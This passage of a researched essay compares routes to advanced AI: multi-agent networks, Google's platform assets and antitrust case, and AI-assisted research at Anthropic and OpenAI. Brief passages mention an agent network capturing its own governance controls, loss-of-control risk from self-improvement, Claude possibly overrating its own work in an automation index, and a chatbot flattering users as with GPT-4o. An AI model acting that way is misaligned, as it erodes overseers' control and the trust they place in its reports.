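Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams performed 0.3 percent worse than single agents, so the type of task mattered much more than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues limited the number of steps but didn't strictly equalize compute. They report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as single agents, which may account for some of the gain on financial work.

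In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete about 45 percent of the tasks. They nevertheless argue that smarter models will increase the need for teams, if the design suits the task. But better models will pass the 45 percent threshold more often on any fixed set of tasks, which suggests that teams will be needed less. Teams could still be useful on tasks that the best models mostly fail, and patchwork AGI would have to appear on those tasks.

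Other results are mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate scored 1.3 points higher than repeated sampling at comparable compute on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Combining answers from different models gained 2.7 points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found debate 1.5 points worse on the same test. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of a planner, an executor and a critic only tied with one agent, even with two to three times the compute.

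These experiments used small teams, often copies of the same model, so they are a weak test of a network with thousands of agents and private data sources. But they make it hard to argue that simply connecting more agents will produce general ability.

### Gradual or sudden emergence

Patchwork AGI could arrive slowly, as agents with new skills join the network, or suddenly, if somebody introduced a better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a new orchestrator might choose agents and tools much better, so the network's ability would jump without anyone training a new model. Agents might not even need an orchestrator if they could find each other and buy the skills they lacked.

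Kim and colleagues found that agents working separately on the financial tasks succeeded about 55 percent of the time, and that adding an orchestrator raised this to 63.1 percent. In Minecraft, the best team design did twice as well as the worst but still did worse than a single agent, so a good orchestrator would have used only one agent. These are moderate gains from a few simple designs. A sudden jump in ability would be more likely if the network had built up many skills that existing orchestrators used badly.

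There might be no clear moment when general ability arrives, so Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for several signs. The main one is that groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general ability. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that groups complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. Another sign would be an "intelligence core", a stable cluster of agents that exchange a great deal of work.

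The financial report would show the main sign if the observer tested each agent only with its own tools, so a fair test would also give the best available model all of the tools and the same compute. Finding clusters requires records of which agents work together, which whoever runs the network would have but outsiders might not.

### Who owns the network

Many agents can cooperate without forming a platform. In *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-3 work together inside one company, OpenBrain, so the scenario still follows the single-lab pathway. A network that serves the outside world would fit the platform pathway only if it belonged to one platform firm, rather than to several firms or to nobody.

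One firm could control a network without building most of its agents, much as a phone company can control an app store full of other people's apps. It would have several ways to do this:

- Accounts. An agent cannot answer someone's email or book a trip without access to their messages and calendar. The firm that holds the accounts can decide which agents get it.
- Payments. Agents that buy services from each other need a way to pay. The firm that provides it can charge a fee, see what sells and cut off an agent it dislikes.
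- App stores. The store's owner decides which agents people can install and which ones they see first.
- Default assistants. Most people would probably give their requests to whatever assistant came with their phone or office software, and that assistant would choose which agents did the work.

The default assistant would probably matter most, because it would orchestrate the other agents. Its owner could make specialised agents compete on price while keeping the customers. The owner would also collect deployment data on which agents succeeded at which tasks, and could use that data to train its own replacements for the most profitable agents.

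If several firms shared the network, an assistant from one could use agents from the others. No single firm would have the whole network's ability, and any of them could withdraw its part. This would be close to the shared takeoff that Hanson expected. Open protocols make it easier for rivals to connect, but they don't guarantee that outcome. Anyone can publish a website, for example, but they may still depend on a search engine for visitors.

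A network that nobody owned would be harder to govern, since no company could switch it off or take responsibility for everything it did. Nie and colleagues hope *Holos* will help create a fully decentralised network of this kind, but it currently provides the hosting, orchestrator and reward system on one platform.

Making such a network safe could also give it something close to an owner. Tomašev and colleagues want a central directory that links every agent to a legally responsible person or company and can block agents and freeze their deposits. They recognise that a powerful group, or the network itself, might capture these controls and use them for its own ends, so they also propose limits on the power and compute that any one orchestrator or owner can accumulate. A platform firm that already ran the accounts and payments would be an obvious candidate to run the directory, but it would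 then have to enforce those limits on itself.

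## Google: what data, chips and users have contributed

Google already runs most of what a firm would need to control a network of agents, including Android and its app store, Chrome, Gmail and the most widely used search engine. It also trains its own frontier models. If data, chips and users are what produce advanced AI, Google should have developed it first, or at least be very hard to beat. Its history is therefore the best real-world test of the platform pathway.

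Long before ChatGPT, some people expected search to lead to AI. In an interview in 2000, Google's co-founder Larry Page called AI the ultimate version of his search engine, because a perfect search engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what each user wanted. In Wired's *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* (2014), the writer Kevin Kelly argued that Google was using search to improve its AI, rather than AI to improve its search. Someone who searches for pictures of the Easter Bunny and clicks on the best one, for example, teaches the AI what the Easter Bunny looks like.

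Kelly predicted that AI would be Google's main product by 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, search still brought in about half the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to figures in IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown*. But AI now writes part of the search results page, so search and AI are no longer easy to tell apart as products.

### What Google owns

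Dias (2026) notes in *Nothing is on Fire at Google* that Google's AI assistant, Gemini, passed a billion monthly users in August 2026. AI Mode, a conversational form of Google Search, has also passed a billion. Most other measures of Google's size grew quickly too in the year to autumn 2026. The figures below are from IBTimes UK, except the older Gemini and cloud figures, which are from *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’* by Bergen and Purnell (2025).

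| Measure | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the Gemini app | 650 million | 1 billion |
| Tokens per minute through Google's model interfaces for developers | under 8 billion | nearly 32 billion |
| Cloud revenue, third quarter | $15.2 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Capital spending, third quarter | about $24 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Cash left after capital spending, third quarter | $24.6 billion | −$9.1 billion |

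Alphabet expects its capital spending to be between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026 and to rise significantly in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. Its operations no longer cover the cost. In the third quarter they brought in $42.3 billion, $9.1 billion less than Alphabet spent on data centres and other capital projects. It borrowed $28.7 billion that quarter and raised another $12.4 billion by selling shares. It could sustain this spending for some time, since it still had $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities.

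Google also designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units or TPUs. It began more than a decade ago to produce search results faster, and later adapted the chips for AI. Bergen and Purnell describe Google as one of the few companies that make everything from the chips to the apps, which gives it more control than OpenAI has and fewer suppliers to pay.

Even so, Google can't turn money into compute as fast as it would like. In PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI search latency and Google's 180bn bet*, Alphabet's chief executive explains that memory makers cannot expand quickly. He considers the number of silicon wafers that chip factories can start processing an even more fundamental limit. Both limits also apply to the TPUs Google designs itself, because they need wafers and memory too.

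Google must also share its chips with the companies that rent computing power from Google Cloud, including Google's direct competitors in AI. Pichai said in April 2026 that half of capital spending was going towards Google Cloud, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*.

Google has data and distribution. It keeps much of the data from its search index, Android phones and YouTube for itself. For more than a decade, it paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default.

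### What the antitrust case found about data

In 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had used those payments to maintain an illegal monopoly in search. As part of that decision, the court found that data from users make a search engine better. JD Supra summarises the reasoning as a loop in which a larger search engine collects more user data, which improves its results and attracts more users. The larger audience brings in advertisers, whose money helps the search engine grow further.

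The data are records of what people did after a search. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes the court's examples, which include the link a user clicks, how long the user hovers over it and how quickly the user returns from the page. The court called such data "a critical input that directly improves" search quality at every stage.

Scale matters because so many searches are rare. Suppose one search in a hundred million is for a particular phrase. A search engine that handles five billion searches a day gets that phrase 50 times a day, while one that handles a hundred million gets it once. The smaller engine would need about seven weeks to collect as many examples as the larger one collects in a day.

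Generative AI had changed the case by the time the court decided on remedies in September 2025. No witness at the first trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing focused on it. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia treated the remedies as a way both to revive competition in search and to stop Google's dominance there from carrying over into AI.

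The court barred Google from making exclusive deals for the Gemini app, Search, Chrome or Google Assistant. Google also cannot require phone makers to install Gemini in return for a licence to its app store. It can still pay for placement, and it keeps Chrome. For six years, Google must give approved rivals, called Qualified Competitors, some of its search index and user-interaction data. Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* notes that a company can qualify by showing that it will use the data to compete with Google in search or AI.

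The sharing may not achieve much. The Knight-Georgetown Institute estimates that Google's web index is at least ten times as large as its nearest rival's, and worries that the court narrowed the plaintiffs' proposals so much that they became ineffective.

Both sides have appealed. Google is contesting the monopoly ruling and the order to share data, and told the appeals court in October 2026 that it had earned its dominance (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). The federal government wants the court to uphold the ruling but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*). The states that sued alongside the federal government also want the court to ban Google from paying for default placement, arguing that it could otherwise use the profits of its past conduct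 to buy future defaults (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court will hear oral arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

### Whether the finding applies to language models

The court's finding is about ranking web pages, so it applies most directly to language models when they look things up. To answer a question about today's news, a chatbot has to search the web and use what it finds, which developers call grounding. The quality of its answer depends partly on the search engine, so an AI company without a good one has a clear reason to want Google's data. But grounding gives a model facts to work with and doesn't make it better at writing software or planning an experiment.

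The finding is much less relevant to training. Pre-training uses the text of web pages, and any company with a web crawler can collect most of that without click data. A click shows which page satisfied someone but very little about how to do a job, and Reed thinks records of work are what AI lacks most.

The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is its own deployment data, but these are harder to learn from. Someone who returns from a web page after two seconds has shown fairly clearly that it didn't help, whereas users' approval of a chatbot's answers can mislead its developer, as it did with GPT-4o.

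The court claimed no expertise in the engineering of generative AI, and complained that the case required it to "gaze into a crystal ball". It let AI companies receive search data because it wanted to keep a new market open. That reason is sensible, but it is not a finding that search data produce better language models.

If rivals get the data, their progress will give some idea of what the data are worth. That test has hardly begun. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the judge complained at the end of October 2026, nearly a year after his final order, that preparations for sharing the data were still dragging on.

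### From ChatGPT to Gemini 3

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had pioneered the underlying technology and had profits, data and computing infrastructure that OpenAI lacked. OpenAI also had no search engine, phone operating system or office software, yet ChatGPT was the first serious threat to Google's search business in years. Google responded by declaring an internal "code red".

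This is strong evidence that owning a platform isn't enough to be first. It doesn't show that the platform was useless, since Google may have been able to release something similar and chosen not to, but assets don't put a firm ahead if it leaves them unused.

In early 2023 Google combined its AI teams under Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind had spent several years on research such as predicting the shapes of proteins, which won a Nobel prize but earned Google little money. Google started to catch up after the merger put more of its researchers into one laboratory, which worked almost entirely on general-purpose models.

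Gemini 3 arrived in November 2025, almost exactly three years after ChatGPT. It led two closely watched rankings, LMArena and Humanity's Last Exam, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "clearly a tier 1 LLM". In the *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai called the launch a major milestone. The Gemini app had 650 million users, still fewer than ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

Google was still ahead the following February. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by four points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and cost less than half as much to run. Google's own chips could explain the lower cost, but so could a more efficient model.

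### The flagship that never came out

Google's lead soon disappeared. In April 2026, while Anthropic was previewing its Mythos model, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees that DeepMind had to move faster, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). In a memo that month, he wrote that Google had to "urgently bridge the gap" with Claude in agentic coding, in which a model completes long programming tasks by itself.

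In May, Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but it had not done so by mid-July. Dias cites a Bloomberg report that the model's coding had fallen short of Google's goals, and that changing the training data had not fixed the problem as well as Google had hoped. Google kept releasing smaller models and eventually shelved 3.5 Pro.

A shortage of compute seems to have contributed. Dias also cites a Reuters report that limited computing capacity and disputes between the leaders of different parts of Gemini had left areas such as coding short of resources. Cloud executives were fighting with DeepMind over chips. Very few companies own as much compute as Google, but its researchers benefit only from what they are allowed to use.

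Alberto suggested in July, in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, that Google had withdrawn on purpose. In his theory, which he presents as informed speculation, Hassabis did not believe that coding agents were the right route to AGI and preferred to bet on world models, which learn to simulate the physical world. Google could fund a slower bet from its existing profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic needed AI to succeed quickly to have a business.

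Brin's memo and the attempt to fix Gemini's coding are hard to reconcile with a deliberate withdrawal. But people at Google may have wanted different things, and the theory might describe Hassabis better than it describes the company.

Hassabis stepped aside on 5 August to become DeepMind's chair, and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over the laboratory. The two original technical leaders of Gemini left to found a startup. The next day, staff learned that some teams would move from DeepMind to the rest of Google. The Business Times links these changes to Google's efforts to regain the lead and to its long campaign to put DeepMind's work into more of its products.

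### Gemini 4 and AI that helps to build AI

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released three more Gemini 4 models over the next two months. Carbon has advanced cybersecurity abilities, and Google first offered it only to a group of trusted defenders. Hydrogen and Neon followed, and Kavukcuoglu says Neon balances performance and cost.

According to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who interviewed Pichai in October, Argon beat the best models OpenAI and Anthropic had released on benchmarks for coding, maths, science and office work. Pichai admitted that it still needed to improve at some kinds of coding. Anthropic also had unreleased models that the comparison didn't cover, so Google may still have been behind the models its rivals were using internally.

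Brin had said that one of Argon's main innovations was greater use of the model in its own development. Pichai agreed that this had been critical, but told Kantrowitz that Google was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement. He described loops in which agents automate some of the work in various parts of model development, alongside human researchers. He also said that Argon had made a big difference to Google's own developers because it could handle problems that earlier models could not.

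Kavukcuoglu was more emphatic in November. He told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models, and that people would continue to oversee the process because of the risk of losing control (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect and no full account of how Google trains its models.

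The two accounts are compatible, since AI can speed up research considerably while people still run it. But neither gives outsiders much to check, and both come from executives with a product to sell. Google's quarterly capital spending also more than doubled that same year, and in July Pichai told investors about the company's "most ambitious pre-training run yet". DeepMind got a new head, and Google had an urgent reason to give coding more chips. Any of these could have produced a much better model without help from AI.

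Despite that uncertainty, Pichai's explanation bears on which pathway is more likely. Google has the most to gain from the platform account, but its leaders attribute its recovery partly to AI doing AI research, which is the mechanism of the single-lab pathway. Pichai gave this as a reason to stay at the frontier. He thinks the best models will be better at developing the next ones, so a company that settled for good-enough models in its products would fall behind in research too.

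He also expects users to always have several agents working together for them, which is closer to the patchwork hypothesis. A firm like Google could pursue both by using its best models for research and running the network in which everyone else's agents work.

### Whether Google would threaten its own business

Dias, who has worked in search for 20 years, long expected Google to win the AI race but had changed his mind by September 2026. He accepts that Google has the cash, chips, data and users, but argues that being able to do something doesn't mean a company will choose to do it.

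Dias's first example is Google's chips. Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend $200 billion over five years on Google's cloud and chips. Renting TPUs to Anthropic brings in money now, whereas using them to train another Gemini model is a gamble. In the second quarter, Google's cloud revenue rose 82 percent while Gemini's coding fell short of the company's targets. He thinks a company that had to win would have used the chips to train Gemini.

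His other example is search. Google put its AI answers inside the results page and added advertisements to them. An assistant that compares contracts or books a trip without showing a results page could really threaten search, because nobody would click on an advertisement. Dias notes that Google was furthest behind in this kind of AI and doubts that this was a coincidence.

His precedent is Microsoft, which could promote its search engine, Bing, through Windows, Office and its web browser, and added OpenAI's technology to Bing in February 2023. Three and a half years later, Bing had 4.5 percent of the world's searches. This shows that good distribution and a good model don't guarantee success. But Microsoft was competing against Google's default deals, which the court found had harmed competition, so its failure is also evidence of how much distribution can protect a leader.

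Pichai rejected the charge when he spoke to Kantrowitz. He said that Google's cloud business was "forgoing short-term revenues" to free compute for frontier AI, and that Google had never intended to settle for cheaper models. Pichai (2026) also reported, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, that search revenue had risen by 17 percent. In the third quarter, the number of searches grew faster than at any time in the previous five years.

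Google announced Argon the day after Dias published his post. A company uninterested in frontier research would not have paid for its largest pre-training run, so the simplest version of Dias's argument is wrong. Google's willingness to forgo cloud revenue is harder to judge, because Pichai did not say how much it had given up. Cloud revenue grew by 103 percent in the third quarter, so Google still had a great deal to sell beyond what it kept for research.

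Dias's point about search has held up better. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 17 percent to 12 percent between the second and third quarters, even though searches grew unusually fast. One quarter proves little, but this is roughly what we would expect if people were asking more questions and clicking on fewer advertisements. The better Google's assistant gets, the more the company stands to lose by letting people use it instead of search. That gives Google a reason to hold back certain products, but much less reason to hold back research, since research inside DeepMind doesn't draw people away from search advertisements.

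### Compute, users and data considered separately

Compute has the clearest connection with results. Gemini's coding suffered when Google was short of chips, and the model that followed its largest pre-training run was much better. But having access to compute matters more than owning all the chips. Anthropic passed Google in coding while renting some of its chips from Google, and in October 2025 it had announced plans to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Google's chips have therefore also helped a rival take the lead from it, whereas in the simplest version of the platform pathway a firm's chips add to its own lead.

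Users have contributed a great deal of money through searches and advertisements, which pay for much of the research and many of the data centres. This lets Alphabet spend on a scale that few companies could match. A company can also get this advantage without a platform, as investors and business customers have paid for OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute.

There is much less evidence that having more users makes Google's models more capable. The Gemini app grew from 650 million users to a billion between November 2025 and August 2026. In the United States, its share of prompts typed into AI assistants rose from 17 percent in January to 30 percent in June, according to Comscore figures that Dias cites. Over the same months, Google's best model went from leading its rivals to trailing them in coding. If deployment data quickly made models better, Google should not have fallen behind. The effect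 could still be slow, so that conversations from 2026 improve the models of 2027, or limited to the everyday questions that most people ask.

Recent experience suggests that good models attract users at least as much as a large user base improves models. Argon processed almost 25 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours, about three times as many as Gemini 3 had. Neon set daily records on the Gemini app and on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, although Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* notes that Kavukcuoglu gave no user numbers. He said people had been willing to change platforms when they found something that worked better. That willingness helped Google in November, but it also means its new users could leave just as easily. Patel's prediction that customers will find it hard to leave would apply only once models had continual learning.

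The contribution of data is the hardest to judge. The antitrust case gives good evidence that user data improve search, but in the clearest test for Gemini, changing the training data failed to fix its coding. Google may have had the wrong data. It has enormous numbers of searches and videos, but coding agents need records of long programming tasks, including the mistakes and corrections. Antigravity could now supply some of these records, though Google had to build a competitive coding product before it could collect them.

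A fair test would compare two versions of Gemini trained with the same compute, one with Google's private data and one without. Only Google could run this test, and the result would depend partly on whether it felt free to include documents from businesses that use its office software.

Google's data may be more useful for AI that has to understand the physical world. Pichai told Kantrowitz that Argon leads on benchmarks of embodied reasoning, which test skills a robot would need, and credited Google's work on world models. A model could learn a lot from video about how objects move, and YouTube gives Google an enormous supply. But Pichai did not credit YouTube, and a high benchmark score does not show that a robot could work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

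## Anthropic and OpenAI: laboratories that use their own models for research

Google's leaders say AI helped them catch up, but they have given outsiders few figures to check. Anthropic and OpenAI have published many more figures on how their models speed up their own research, so the two labs are the main real-world test of the single-lab pathway. Most of these figures are self-reported. METR's report on Anthropic is the main exception, though METR worked largely from data Anthropic supplied.

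### Two ways of counting Claude's work

The simplest measure of Anthropic's use of its own models is the share of its merged code that Claude writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, put that share at over 80 percent in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September it was above 90 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

A rise from 80 to 90 percent in the share of Anthropic's code written by AI could mean that staff wrote as much code as before while the total doubled, or that the total stayed the same and staff wrote half as much. The percentage doesn't measure how useful the extra AI-written code was.

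Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company described in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, comes closer to measuring who is in charge of the work. Anthropic had its own models rate its AI research and development work by level of automation. At the fourth level, Claude leads the work and people supervise. By this measure, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August.

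Claude rates its own contributions to projects, and would inflate the index if it overrated them. But a constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, and a slight bias could hardly turn 1 percent into 26 percent. A more serious limitation is that the index measures who does the work but not how fast the work goes.

### Why a fivefold gain can shrink to 1.67

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half of them spent on coding, and AI makes coding five times as fast. The coding now takes 10 days instead of 50, but everything else still takes 50. The project takes 60 days, so it goes only 1.67 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, then

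overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, the company's progress came to depend on how quickly people could review it. Anthropic described this as a textbook example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 5 times as fast | 20 times as fast | Instantaneous |
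|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20 |

Once AI is fast at part of a job, speeding up that part further helps much less than extending AI to the rest. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 10 by June 2027, which on this calculation would require AI to speed up more than 90 percent of the work. If the 26 percent that Claude leads in Anthropic's index took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast.

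The formula doesn't account for the possibility that people might do different work when some of it takes less effort. A team that can write the code for an experiment in an hour may try ideas it would once have dismissed as too much trouble. That could make the true gain larger than the formula implies, if there are enough chips to run the extra experiments.

Employees' estimates are much higher than any of these figures. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, The Indian Express reports. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's speed is not the same as the company's. Still, the staff estimate and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress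 is about 1.9 times as fast could both be roughly right. AI would produce that overall speedup if it made just over half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

People also tend to take on less valuable work when work becomes easier. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), participants' median estimates were that AI had made them 3 times as fast but their output only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

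### Has AI doubled the pace at Anthropic?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI accelerating research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

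In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. It had found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

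METR's larger report, published the same day, gave the estimate of 1.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the 0.9 gain would mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is below the threshold, but METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could easily be above it.

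When METR included models from all developers in the calculation, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR's possible explanations for the difference were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The choice of benchmarks may also matter. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that Mythos appeared to represent six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version, whereas outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks. If so, some of the acceleration reflects progress in the abilities Anthropic works on hardest. Those abilities are also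 the most useful for AI research, so the narrower result is still important.

METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The redactions are a bigger problem for outsiders. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the removed details were commercially sensitive and useful to other developers.

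Anthropic's position then changed within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, with a filing to investors on 10 November. In the system card, Anthropic says it does not think this model has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. In the filing, the company says it has determined that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Anthropic had stopped waiting for proof from a released model, which is sensible for an early warning. But the announcement is therefore mostly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurements.

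### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) says that the company has reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

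By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as one day. Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours than its people worked. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* warns against reading 3.1 workdays as three extra researchers. The figure counts hours of work handed to agents, some of which a person may have done faster or not bothered to do. A more telling figure is how often the agents needed rescuing. OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and compared them by how long a person would have taken. Between January and July, agents succeeded more often on tasks of several lengths, but over half of the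 successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI also classified its agents' work using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents wrote more text for all of these activities in August than in January, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the total. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

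OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but the company had also acquired much more compute. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not easily separate the two effects and that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its figures for code and agent use. It has not estimated how much faster its research is going, so its evidence is less dramatic than Anthropic's, but it is more useful in one way because outsiders can see where the agents fail.

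### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam used these figures in September to argue that self-improvement was real but far from explosive. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reaction helps explain Naam's estimate. On a simple reading, each improvement in AI leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large, which leads to a third that is smaller by the same proportion, and so on. All the later rounds together add only 11 to 25 percent to the original gain. Such a loop would make AI companies more productive without accelerating out of control.

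Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons. OpenAI's data suggested that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. He also expected diminishing returns, and thought that speeding up research would take exponentially more chips and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion after finding that each unit of AI progress had cost more than the one before. They estimated that new ideas in AI were probably becoming harder to find.

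Naam also said there was no sign yet that AI progress was speeding up. METR's report, published two months later, is evidence against that claim. Even the least favourable of its main comparisons, the 1.4 for all developers, is an acceleration. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found fast progress in publicly available models, but warned that the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

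A faster pace for one year doesn't refute the argument about diminishing returns, because the loop could still die out later. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Patel gives a different reason to doubt Naam. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In both fields, he argues, a very persistent system can find many results that people have missed. The comparison fits the small improvements that make up much of AI research, but it fits large training runs less well, because they are slow and expensive to repeat, while a failed proof wastes only the time spent on it.

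Naam has since added figures from Google to his case, which also suggest that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. METR likewise found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Naam and METR disagree mainly about how soon that will change.

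### Research companies with a billion users

OpenAI and Anthropic both began as research laboratories, and customers now pay for much of what they do. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 800 million in late 2025. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has grown even faster. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, and $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

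Financial Express reports that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September. Anthropic also put its net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that the same customers were spending about nine times as much as before. By the third quarter, over half of the large customers used both Claude Platform, on which they build their own software, and at least one of Anthropic's own applications, up from about 30 percent at the end of 2025.

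This begins to look like the platform pathway, but the money funds a single-lab strategy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. A company would make such commitments only if it expected sales to keep growing very quickly or was confident that investors would cover the difference.

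Customers have also come close to covering the cost of Anthropic's research and service, apart from the large investments still to come. The company had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but most of that came from changes in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares, which the operating result excludes.

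It is much harder to find evidence that customers' data matter as much as their money. OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic, but Anthropic has the larger reported speed-up in research. Business customers often choose an AI company because it promises not to train on their data, so Anthropic probably gets less training material for each dollar of revenue than a consumer company would. A comparison of two companies is weak evidence, but this one gives little support to the idea that the company with the most conversations will have the best models.

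The most useful deployment data for training models to do AI research may come from a laboratory's own staff. When an OpenAI researcher gives an agent a task, corrects it halfway through and then accepts or discards the result, the session records how a skilled person does research. Reed thinks AI lacks such records in most jobs, and Davidson thought a laboratory could collect them from its own staff. OpenAI already keeps enough of them to measure where people had to intervene. If it also trains on them, its models learn to do research from its own researchers, and that step does not require the billion people who use ChatGPT.

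### What the companies keep to themselves

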